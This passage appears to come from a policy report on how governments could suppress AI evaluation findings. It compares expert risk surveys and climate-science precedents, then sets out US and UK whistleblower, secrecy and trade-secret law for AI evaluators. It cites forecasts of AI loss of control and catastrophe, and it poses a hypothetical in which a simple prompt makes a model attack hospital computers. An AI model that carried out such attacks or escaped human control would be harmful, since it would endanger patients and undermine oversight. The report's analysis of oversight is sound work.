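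Another source is a panel of experts, initially 339, who have answered regular forecasting surveys since June 2025. Their results appear beside those of "superforecasters," people with outstanding records at predicting world events. Forecasting Research's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the panel's answers from May and June 2026 for scenarios of slow and rapid AI progress.

| Survey | What experts estimated | Result |
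|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment, with no deadline | Median 5% |
| Saeri and colleagues, late 2025 | A million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm by 2030, from AI with dangerous capabilities | Mean 21.5% |
| Forecasting Research, mid-2026 | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2030 | Median 0.08% if progress is slow, 1% if rapid |
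| Forecasting Research, mid-2026 | The same catastrophe by 2100 | Median 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |

Much of the large gap between the two estimates for 2030 comes from their different definitions. One sets the threshold at 10 percent of humanity, which is more than 800 million people, whereas Saeri and colleagues would have counted a purely financial disaster costing $100 billion.

The standing panel also considered a smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this a 62 percent chance by 2050 and, if it happened, a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2031. Multiplying the two gives roughly 15 percent by 2031, which is within the 12.8 to 21.5 percent range that Saeri and colleagues obtained for their most serious risks. The comparison is rough, since 50 deaths is a much lower threshold than a million, but it suggests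 that experts disagree less when they consider similar events.

Experts still disagree a good deal. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that differences between experts accounted for about half of the variation in forecasts in the standing panel's first surveys. When Saeri and colleagues asked people to name the three risks that worried them most, the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 26.8 percent of lists.

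Survey results also depend on how the question is asked. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries what worried them most about AI, without suggesting any answers. UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes concerns very different from those in the public debate about extinction. Intelligibberish's blog post *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) puts the share who named existential risk at 3 percent. Its title overstates the result, because a researcher who gives extinction a 5 percent chance may still worry more about fraud, which is already happening.

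The estimates depend just as much on who answers. At a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience's average estimate of the probability of extinction or disempowerment was 50.5 percent, but people who attend such an event are not a random sample. Close agreement can also be weak evidence if the respondents, human or machine, aren't independent. In the November 2026 study that gives researchers' range as 0 to 100 percent, 241 language models also answered the extinction question. Their median estimate was 10 percent, and nine-tenths of them fell between 3.5 and 15.8 percent, but models trained on much of the same text could easily repeat the same guess.

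Experts can also agree on what to do without agreeing on a probability. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a recent survey favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns of "a real risk" that AI will advance faster than people can understand or control it. The signatories accept that it is hard to predict how much automated research would speed up progress. Because they chose to sign, their number shows that the concern is common inside the companies, but it doesn't show what a typical employee thinks.

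### What the international reports settle

The International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs, is AI's closest equivalent to an IPCC assessment. The UK institute hosts its secretariat, and more than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026. Governments nominate advisers who comment on drafts, but the writers decide what goes in, which gives them more freedom than IPCC authors have over their summaries. It also means that no government has formally agreed to any sentence, so a minister who contradicts the report isn't contradicting something their government approved.

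The report's firmest findings are about what models can do and how they behave in tests. By early 2026 its writers agreed that models had improved quickly at mathematics, programming and working without supervision, but still failed at some simple tasks. They also agreed that pre-release tests often predict real-world behavior poorly. But the report describes experts as divided over whether people might lose control of AI. Some consider it implausible, while others think it likely enough to prepare for.

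The UN General Assembly created a separate 40-member scientific panel on AI in August 2025 to summarize research every year without recommending policies. It approved the panel's members in February 2026 over the objections of the United States. An IPCC summary is useful against a government partly because that government has usually accepted it, but American officials can dismiss the UN panel as a body their government voted against.

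### The skeptics' case

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the best-known skeptical position in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because companies have to turn a new method into a product and customers then have to reorganize their work around it. Hospitals, banks and other places where mistakes have serious consequences tend to reorganize slowly. In the meantime, they argue, people can keep control through ordinary precautions such as audits, limited permissions and backup systems. Narayanan and Kapoor regard catastrophes from AI pursuing its own goals as speculative and want governments to concentrate on making society resilient.

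"AI as Normal Technology" argues that AI will change society gradually, mainly because people and institutions take time to adopt it. Rapid gains in test scores don't refute this, because they don't show how fast people adopt AI. Hacking is a harder case for the argument, since criminals can use AI without waiting for an institution such as a hospital to buy it.

They have also argued that safety isn't a property of a model on its own. A persuasive email may be marketing or fraud, and a model asked to write one often has no information about which. If they are right, a worrying laboratory score may be a poor guide to the harm a model would do, and a minister could reasonably decline to act on it. That would justify publishing the score with an explanation of its limits, but not hiding it.

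The skeptics need the test scores as much as anyone. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reduce uncertainty by gathering better evidence. They also predict that AI won't do much better than trained people at forecasting elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If a government tester found otherwise on either point and officials suppressed the result, the skeptics would lose a chance to learn that they were wrong.

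### A test score and a forecast

Other testers can check a claim about what a model did, but not a claim about what AI will do. Forecasting Research's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) contains one claim of each kind.

METR measures how long software tasks take human experts, gives the same tasks to a model, and calculates the task length at which the model succeeds 80 percent of the time. On May 8, 2026, it reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. Less than three weeks earlier, the best model's figure was an hour and a half.

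Suppose a government evaluator had obtained this result, and an official who disliked it had changed the figure to one hour. Readers could see that the official had suppressed a finding, whether they thought extinction was impossible or likely. Another team with access to the model could run the same tasks and show that the one-hour figure was wrong.

The tasks are all software tasks and may be tidier than most paid work, so the official might have had a fair objection. An honest reviewer with that objection would ask the evaluator to add a warning and would leave the figure alone.

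In the same survey, experts predicted when AI would, at a reasonable cost, outperform nearly all professionals at work that doesn't require physical labor. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25 percent chance that it comes before 2039 and a 25 percent chance that it comes after 2065. Researchers can't check these forecasts by repeating an experiment.

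Ten government experts might estimate the chance that AI will kill a tenth of humanity this century at 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 5, 10, 30 and 50 percent. The median is 2 percent and the mean is 10.3 percent. If the report gives the median, its figure will be far below the estimates of the two most worried experts, even though no one has censored them. The choice of average matters more here than most edits would.

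It would become suppression if a minister then deleted the two highest answers, or ordered the experts who gave them not to discuss their reasons, because the full range was politically awkward. The IPCC's annex suggests a protection against this, which is to print all ten answers in the report, without names if necessary, and let the outvoted experts explain their reasons. A reader who later saw only "2 percent" would then know that other answers had been left out.

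Paul Christiano, formerly the US center's head of AI safety and by then at Anthropic, made a forecast of this kind in September 2026. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that he saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term." If he had still been at the center and his colleagues had kept that sentence out of a joint report because they disagreed, he would have lost an argument. The case would look much more like Cooney's edits if his colleagues had agreed with him and the White House had removed the sentence.

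Officials can often get the forecast they want without editing anything. When respected AI experts give estimates ranging from 0 to 100 percent, officials can appoint the ones whose views suit them. Each expert would be writing honestly, and no draft would show interference. Climate officials had far fewer respectable skeptics to choose from.

Real evaluation reports often mix measurements with forecasts, as in "the model broke into the practice network, so attacks on small companies will probably increase." Officials who doubt the forecast can say so in public and leave the measurement alone. If they remove both, the lack of scientific consensus explains only why they removed the forecast.

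Hiding measurements can also keep experts divided. The panel learned from METR's result that the best score was already close to the 3.4 hours its median expert had predicted for the end of 2026. Forecasters who get such results can correct their expectations instead of continuing to guess. Climate scientists reached agreement partly because they could all study the same temperature records. A government that withholds its test results and then cites disagreement among experts may be helping to cause that disagreement.

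### John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin

John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, two scientists at the Livermore nuclear laboratory in California, had a dispute of this kind around 1970. The US Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, funded the laboratory. Gofman, a physician and chemist, had started a biomedical program there in 1963, and Tamplin, a biophysicist, led a group there.

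In 1969 the physicist Ernest Sternglass claimed that fallout from nuclear tests had killed around 400,000 American babies. Tamplin reviewed the claim and concluded that the true number was probably no higher than about 4,000. By Tamplin's account, commission officials wanted him to publish his criticism without his own estimate, which they thought belonged in a more specialized journal. He refused and published both together.

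That October, Gofman and Tamplin challenged the official radiation limit for the general population, an average of 170 millirems a year. Their argument, simplified, was that 30 years at the limit would give a person about 5 rads, a measure of absorbed radiation, and that each rad would raise the cancer rate by about 1 percent. They estimated that the resulting 5 percent rise would mean roughly 16,000 extra cases a year in the United States. They soon doubled the estimate and wanted the limit cut by at least 90 percent.

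The 1 percent figure was the weak point because it came mostly from data on people who had received large doses, such as survivors of the atomic bombs in Japan. Gofman and Tamplin assumed that small doses were proportionally harmful, but other scientists thought the body might repair slight damage. A direct test would have required records on an enormous number of people. The commission also argued that nuclear power exposed the public to only a tiny fraction of the limit, so the 16,000 cases would never occur.

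Tamplin then lost most of his staff. Gofman lost the commission's funding for his cancer research and left Livermore in 1973. Both men saw the cuts as punishment, while the laboratory and the commission attributed them to budgets and priorities. A change of research priorities at an AI institute is ambiguous in the same way, because it could also be either punishment or an ordinary management decision.

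The request about the 4,000 deaths is better evidence of suppression. Tamplin wanted to publish that number, and he said officials had asked him to leave it out while keeping the part that helped them. The number was an estimate based on disputed science, but it was still clear what the officials wanted removed. The commission's public arguments against the 16,000 cases are weaker evidence because its scientists were trying to win a debate, and Gofman and Tamplin could answer them in articles, books and testimony to Congress.

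A National Academy of Sciences committee that reviewed the evidence estimated in November 1972 that exposing everyone to radiation at the limit would cause 3,000 to 15,000 cancer deaths a year. This was well below Gofman and Tamplin's revised figure, but the committee agreed with them that the limit was unnecessarily high. By then the commission had already proposed much stricter rules for the radiation that reactors release.

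The academy's committee could settle part of the dispute because it had access to the studies of bomb survivors and patients. A similar committee on AI would need the government's test results and probably access to the models. It would also have to work faster, since the Livermore dispute took three years to reach that point and companies often replace an AI model within months.

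## Whether climate scientists' legal protections cover AI evaluators

The US center and NOAA are both part of the Commerce Department, so many of the same rules cover the center's AI evaluators and NOAA's climate scientists. Both groups can report a suppressed finding to an inspector general, and the law protects them from retaliation for doing so. They differ most in what they can publish. The department's rules give scientists considerable freedom to discuss their research unless it contains company secrets or classified information, and a finding about an unreleased AI model may contain both.

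Suppose an evaluator at the center finds that a simple prompt makes an unreleased American model attack hospital computers, and her manager removes the result from the report without giving a reason. Suppose also that a NOAA scientist finds from public satellite data that the sea is rising unusually fast along one stretch of coast, and his manager removes that result too.

### What the two may publish

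The Department of Commerce's *Public Communications* (2008), or Department Administrative Order 219-1, covers speeches, articles and interviews by the department's employees. It has no exemption for NOAA or for NIST, which houses the center. The order still seems to be in force, because the department's *Updates* page lists no change to it from 2022 to 2026.

Employees have the most freedom with a "Fundamental Research Communication," which reports the kind of research that scientists ordinarily publish. They must submit written material for approval, but officials are not allowed to reject it because of its policy implications. Press officers can help with style but can't change the substance.

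This freedom doesn't cover proprietary or classified information, anything a federal statute restricts, or matters of policy, budget or management. The *Open Science Petition* (2010) from PEER, a group that supports environmental whistleblowers in government, called the provision a limited "carve-out." The NOAA scientist's finding should qualify if he doesn't say what the government ought to do about the flooding. The evaluator's finding probably doesn't qualify, because it concerns a company's unreleased product.

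If she had found the same weakness in an open-weight model, she would be in nearly the same position as the NOAA scientist. She would still have to show that scientists ordinarily publish such results, which may become harder the longer the publication halt lasts.

The two also have different rights of appeal. If officials refuse to approve the NOAA scientist's paper, he can appeal to the senior career employee in his agency, who should rule within two business days. The evaluator can use that route if someone makes an official report scientifically inaccurate. But if officials refuse to release the report, her appeal goes up the ordinary hierarchy and may end with the deputy secretary, a political appointee.

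The order doesn't authorize anyone to disclose information restricted by "other Executive Branch" policy, which could hurt them equally. Officials might argue that a White House instruction such as the June halt is such a policy, and no court seems to have decided the question. The First Amendment wouldn't help much either, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006) that it doesn't protect what public employees say as part of their jobs.

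### Integrity complaints since 2025

In May 2025 President Trump signed "Restoring Gold Standard Science," an order that requires federal research to be transparent, reproducible and open about uncertainty. It also restored the scientific integrity policies that agencies had on January 19, 2021, until they wrote new ones.

NOAA's *Scientific Integrity* (2021) took effect that day, and NOAA still lists it as current. It forbids managers and political appointees to ask scientists to suppress or alter findings, and it defines suppression to include deliberately withholding research without a "clear and compelling reason." NOAA had since adopted a replacement, but PEER's *Science Integrity at NOAA* found it almost identical, so returning to the 2021 policy changed little in the written rules.

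NIST's *Scientific Integrity* (2019) is the equivalent policy for the evaluator. It also treats suppression as a violation but allows restrictions that protect proprietary information or national security, and restrictions in contracts NIST signed before the research began. If the center had agreed to let a developer block publication, her manager could enforce that agreement without breaking the policy.

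The Department of Commerce's *Scientific Integrity* (2026), a revised order from August, covers both agencies and overrides any conflicting agency policy. It requires honesty, objectivity and transparency but doesn't define suppression. It also prohibits omitting results in a way that makes the research record inaccurate. The evaluator could accuse her manager of that, but the manager could reply that the full results are still in the center's files.

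The August order applies to people at the department, so both scientists could use it to complain about the Commerce staff who carried out the instruction, but not about a White House official who gave it. Evaluators can report concerns to NIST's scientific integrity officer. For units without their own procedure, the department allows up to 171 days from complaint to decision, and a company may have replaced the model by then.

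The people who judge complaints at NOAA may also be changing. The Department of Commerce's *Gold Standard Science Implementation Plan* (2025) called for a process led by a senior appointee to be the "sole and exclusive mechanism" for handling violations there. David Michaels, a public health professor, warned in E&E News' *Trump’s science guidelines could amplify climate skeptics* that appointees would get the final say over how scientists interpret studies. In *A Not So Happy Anniversary*, Barbati-Dajches (2026) argues that the 2025 order weakened integrity protections across the government.

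The older process didn't guarantee that violations would be punished. In 2019 NOAA publicly backed Trump's mistaken claim that Hurricane Dorian threatened Alabama, and criticized the forecasters who had corrected him. An outside panel found that NOAA's acting head, Neil Jacobs, had violated the agency's integrity policy. Nobody seems to have disciplined him, and in 2025 he became NOAA's permanent head. An AI evaluator therefore shouldn't expect much from an integrity complaint, especially one about a secret test rather than a public forecast.

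### Whistleblower law and classified results

The Whistleblower Protection Act forbids agencies to punish employees for reporting information they reasonably believe is evidence of illegality, gross mismanagement, gross waste, abuse of authority, or "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety." It doesn't give anyone a right to publish. Since 2012 the law has also protected reports of censored research, but only if the censorship involves or would cause one of those problems.

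The NOAA scientist might be able to argue that his managers broke the law if they kept the result out of a report that Congress requires. The evaluator can't, because no law requires the center to publish. She would probably have to rely on the danger to hospitals, where her case may be stronger than his. Courts consider how likely and how near the harm is, and the danger from a model that has already broken into a practice network is more immediate than a flood expected in 2060. A forecast that future models will be catastrophic would be much harder to protect under the law.

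Whistleblowers can sometimes go to the press. Robert MacLean, a federal air marshal, told a reporter in 2003 that the government planned to save money by canceling assignments that required overnight hotel stays. The Transportation Security Administration fired him for disclosing information that its regulations made confidential. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled for MacLean, holding that only a statute, not an agency's regulation, could "specifically" prohibit a disclosure and remove his protection. By that reasoning, the evaluator wouldn't lose her protection merely because the White House had asked for silence or the center had signed a confidentiality agreement.

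An AI evaluator who gave the press a properly classified finding would lose her legal protection, and prosecutors could charge her under the Espionage Act, which carries up to ten years in prison for each offense. A NOAA scientist who shares public data does not face this risk.

The evaluator can still take a classified finding to the department's inspector general, as long as she follows the rules for handling it. The Whistleblower Protection Act also protects classified disclosures to Congress, but only if the head of an agency outside the intelligence community classified the information and it doesn't reveal intelligence sources or methods. The NSA belongs to the intelligence community, so if it classified her result, that protection wouldn't apply.

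Evaluators employed by the NSA have even less protection, because the act excludes the agency's staff. Separate laws protect them when they report to inspectors general or the congressional intelligence committees, but they can't take a retaliation case to the board that hears other federal employees' appeals. If the government moves more testing from the center to the NSA, the act will cover fewer testers.

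Her manager could also damage her career by having her security clearance suspended. The Supreme Court decided in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that the appeals board can't review the reasons for denying a clearance. Employees can complain that officials took a clearance away in retaliation, but mainly through internal reviews. Many climate scientists don't need a clearance for their work.

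### Company secrets

The evaluator could commit a crime by revealing the finding even if nobody has classified it. The Trade Secrets Act (18 U.S.C. 1905) forbids federal employees to disclose a company's trade secrets, processes or operations unless the law authorizes it. The Act covers what they learn through an official "examination," which fairly describes an AI test. The penalty is up to a year in prison, a fine or both, and the employee must also lose their job.

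Two points matter to her, and courts don't seem to have settled either for AI evaluations:

- A detailed account of how a model's safeguards work is probably a trade secret. A statement that the safeguards failed in 12 of 20 attempts may not be, especially if the government designed the test.
- Under the MacLean ruling, she loses whistleblower protection only if a statute specifically prohibits the disclosure. The Trade Secrets Act is a statute, but its language is broad and it makes an exception for whatever other laws authorize.

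Another law, passed in 2016, protects people who confidentially tell a government official or a lawyer about a trade secret in order to report a suspected violation of law. It may cover federal employees, but it may not protect someone reporting a suppressed finding, because suppressing a finding isn't necessarily illegal. The safer course is to give the details to the inspector general and let investigators deal with the company's claims.

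Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, wouldn't fill this gap, because he wrote it for people who work for AI companies. It could protect an engineer at the developer who found a weakness, but not a government evaluator who found the same one. The bill does not seem to have become law.

### Job protection in 2026

Trump's order of June 3, 2026, *Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service*, moved many senior posts into a category whose holders are easier to fire. The change affected about 8,000 employees, and roughly 97 percent of the positions were at GS-15 (the top grade of the ordinary pay scale) or above, according to FEDagent's *Federal Workforce Shift Begins as 8,000 Positions Move into Schedule Policy/Career*. By Lawfare's count, Commerce was among the five departments with the most positions in the new category.

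Employees in the new category can no longer appeal a firing, demotion or suspension to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employment disputes (McKenzie, 2026, *Trump Moves 8,000 Feds into Schedule Policy/Career Roles*). They also lose access to the Office of Special Counsel, which investigates retaliation. The government's personnel office has told agencies to enforce the whistleblower rules themselves (OPM, 2026). A reclassified employee who accused the Commerce Department of retaliation would therefore have to rely on the department to investigate the claim.

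Staff can check whether the order covers them by looking up their position number in its 229-page appendix. Those who aren't listed keep their existing rights, according to *How to determine if you are now in Schedule Policy Career* (2026). The category is for jobs that influence policy, which doesn't obviously describe an evaluator who runs tests. It fits the evaluator's manager better, so a manager who defended the evaluator's finding might risk more than the evaluator did.

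The same rules apply at NOAA, so this change doesn't by itself favor climate scientists. But Bloomberg Government's *Trump Eases Path to Firing Federal Workers in Landmark Rule* reports that unions planned to revive their lawsuits, and courts could still restore the lost rights.

The administration has also argued that Article II of the Constitution lets it fire career employees without following civil service law. If it is right, an unlisted position number offers little protection. In June, the full appeals court that specializes in such disputes agreed to hear a case about this (Wagner 2026, *In rare move, full appeals court agrees to hear case*). In October, Judge Jesse Furman rejected the argument, writing that accepting it would "unsettle the very equilibrium" of the constitutional system (Wagner 2026, *Judge*). Another judge has since let an immigration judge's challenge go ahead (Wagner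 2026, *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration’s Article II firing of immigration judge*). Higher courts have yet to settle the question.

### The same case in Britain

If the evaluator worked for the UK institute instead, she would be a civil servant, as would a climate scientist at the Met Office, and the Civil Service Code would be part of both their contracts. The code requires civil servants to present the facts accurately and forbids them to ignore "inconvenient facts" when giving advice. It also forbids them to disclose official information without permission, even after they leave.

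The AI evaluator could complain to her manager or a designated officer in her department, and then to the independent Civil Service Commission. The commission can investigate and make recommendations but can't order anyone to publish. If the complaint fails and she can't accept her instructions, she is expected to resign under the Civil Service Code. The same rules apply to the Met Office scientist, but unlike her, he could leave and repeat his work with public data.

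The Official Secrets Act 1989 creates a larger difference. It makes some unauthorized disclosures a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison. A "secret" stamp isn't enough to make a disclosure criminal. For most civil servants, what matters is the subject of the information and the harm that disclosing it would do. Three parts of the act could apply to an AI finding:

- Information about defense is covered if disclosing it would be damaging, which might include a test of a model's military uses.
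- Confidential information from another government is covered on the same condition, and the UK institute shares work with the US center. Information from an American company isn't covered by this rule, because a company isn't a state.
- Information is also covered if disclosing it would be likely to lead to crime. A prompt that makes a model attack hospitals fits this description well, but a bare statement that the safeguards are weak may not.

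No court seems to have applied any of these to an AI evaluation. The evaluator also could not count on arguing that she had acted in the public interest. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled out that defense in 2002 in the case of David Shayler, a former intelligence officer. It left open whether someone could plead necessity, for example to prevent an imminent death. Katharine Gun, a translator at the intelligence agency GCHQ who leaked a memo about the Iraq war, intended to plead necessity, but prosecutors dropped her case in 2004. In 2020 the Law Commission, which advises on reforming the law, recommended a public interest defense, but Parliament has not enacted one.

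The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 lets workers claim compensation if an employer punishes them for whistleblowing. It covers reports of crimes, breaches of legal duties, dangers to health and safety, environmental damage, and attempts to conceal any of these. Environmental damage is close to the Met Office scientist's subject, but the evaluator would probably have to argue that the model endangers people's health or safety.

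She would need to reasonably believe that the danger was "likely," which an appeal tribunal has interpreted as more probable than not. On that reading, a 20 percent chance that a model will help someone shut down a hospital wouldn't qualify, though any sensible official would want to know about it.

The 1998 act doesn't protect a disclosure that is itself a crime, so an evaluator who broke the Official Secrets Act would lose this protection too. The 1998 act also excludes GCHQ employees, which could affect anyone GCHQ lends to the institute. But a British evaluator may be freer than an American one to disclose company secrets. Britain has no general equivalent of the Trade Secrets Act for civil servants, and a confidentiality agreement can't bar disclosures that the 1998 act protects.

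Going to the press is possible but risky. Josie Stewart, a Foreign Office civil servant, told the BBC about failures in the 2021 evacuation from Afghanistan, and lost her clearance and then her job. In 2025 an employment tribunal ruled that the law protected her disclosure and that the dismissal was unfair. Other tribunals don't have to follow the decision, and Stewart had revealed evidence of mismanagement, whereas an AI evaluator's disclosure could reveal a way to attack computers.

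### Inspectors and legislators instead of the press

| Route in the United States | NOAA scientist with public data | Evaluator with a finding on an unreleased model |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing as research | Allowed after review | Excluded if the finding is proprietary or classified |
| Inspector general | Protected | Protected, even if the finding is classified |
| Congress | Protected | Protected if unclassified; otherwise it depends on who classified the finding |
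| Press | Protected if the finding is evidence of serious wrongdoing | A possible crime if the finding is classified or contains trade secrets |
| Speaking after resigning | Can repeat the work with public data | Must keep the secrets and loses access to the model |

An inspector general is the evaluator's best option, because investigators can read the secret report, compare drafts and question the manager. They must also normally keep her name confidential. But they can't order the department to publish the finding, and they may be slow. NASA's inspector general reported on the treatment of climate scientists about two and a half years after the press office blocked James Hansen's interview.

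Inspectors general are also less secure than they used to be, and like AI evaluators, they might lose their jobs over an unwelcome report. In January 2025 Trump dismissed more than a dozen of them without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but didn't reinstate the eight who had sued.

Congress can do more with a finding because it can hold hearings and cut off funding. Under a law dating from 1912, federal employees' right to give Congress information "may not be interfered with or denied." Presidents have long maintained that this doesn't let employees hand over classified information without permission, and the courts haven't settled the dispute. An evaluator could avoid the dispute by telling a committee that a report exists and letting the committee demand it, as long as the report's existence isn't classified.

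Britain has no inspectors general who oversee whole government departments. The head of the National Audit Office can receive whistleblowers' reports about the "proper conduct of public business," which might cover a suppressed finding. Workers can also take such matters to their member of Parliament (MP). But the Official Secrets Act makes no exception for MPs, so an evaluator would still need permission to show an MP a finding that the act covers.

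Legislators can speak more freely than their sources. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read parts of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, aloud in a subcommittee. The Constitution protected him from prosecution for doing so, and British MPs have a similar immunity for what they say in Parliament. Neither immunity would stop prosecutors from charging an AI evaluator who gave a legislator secret information.
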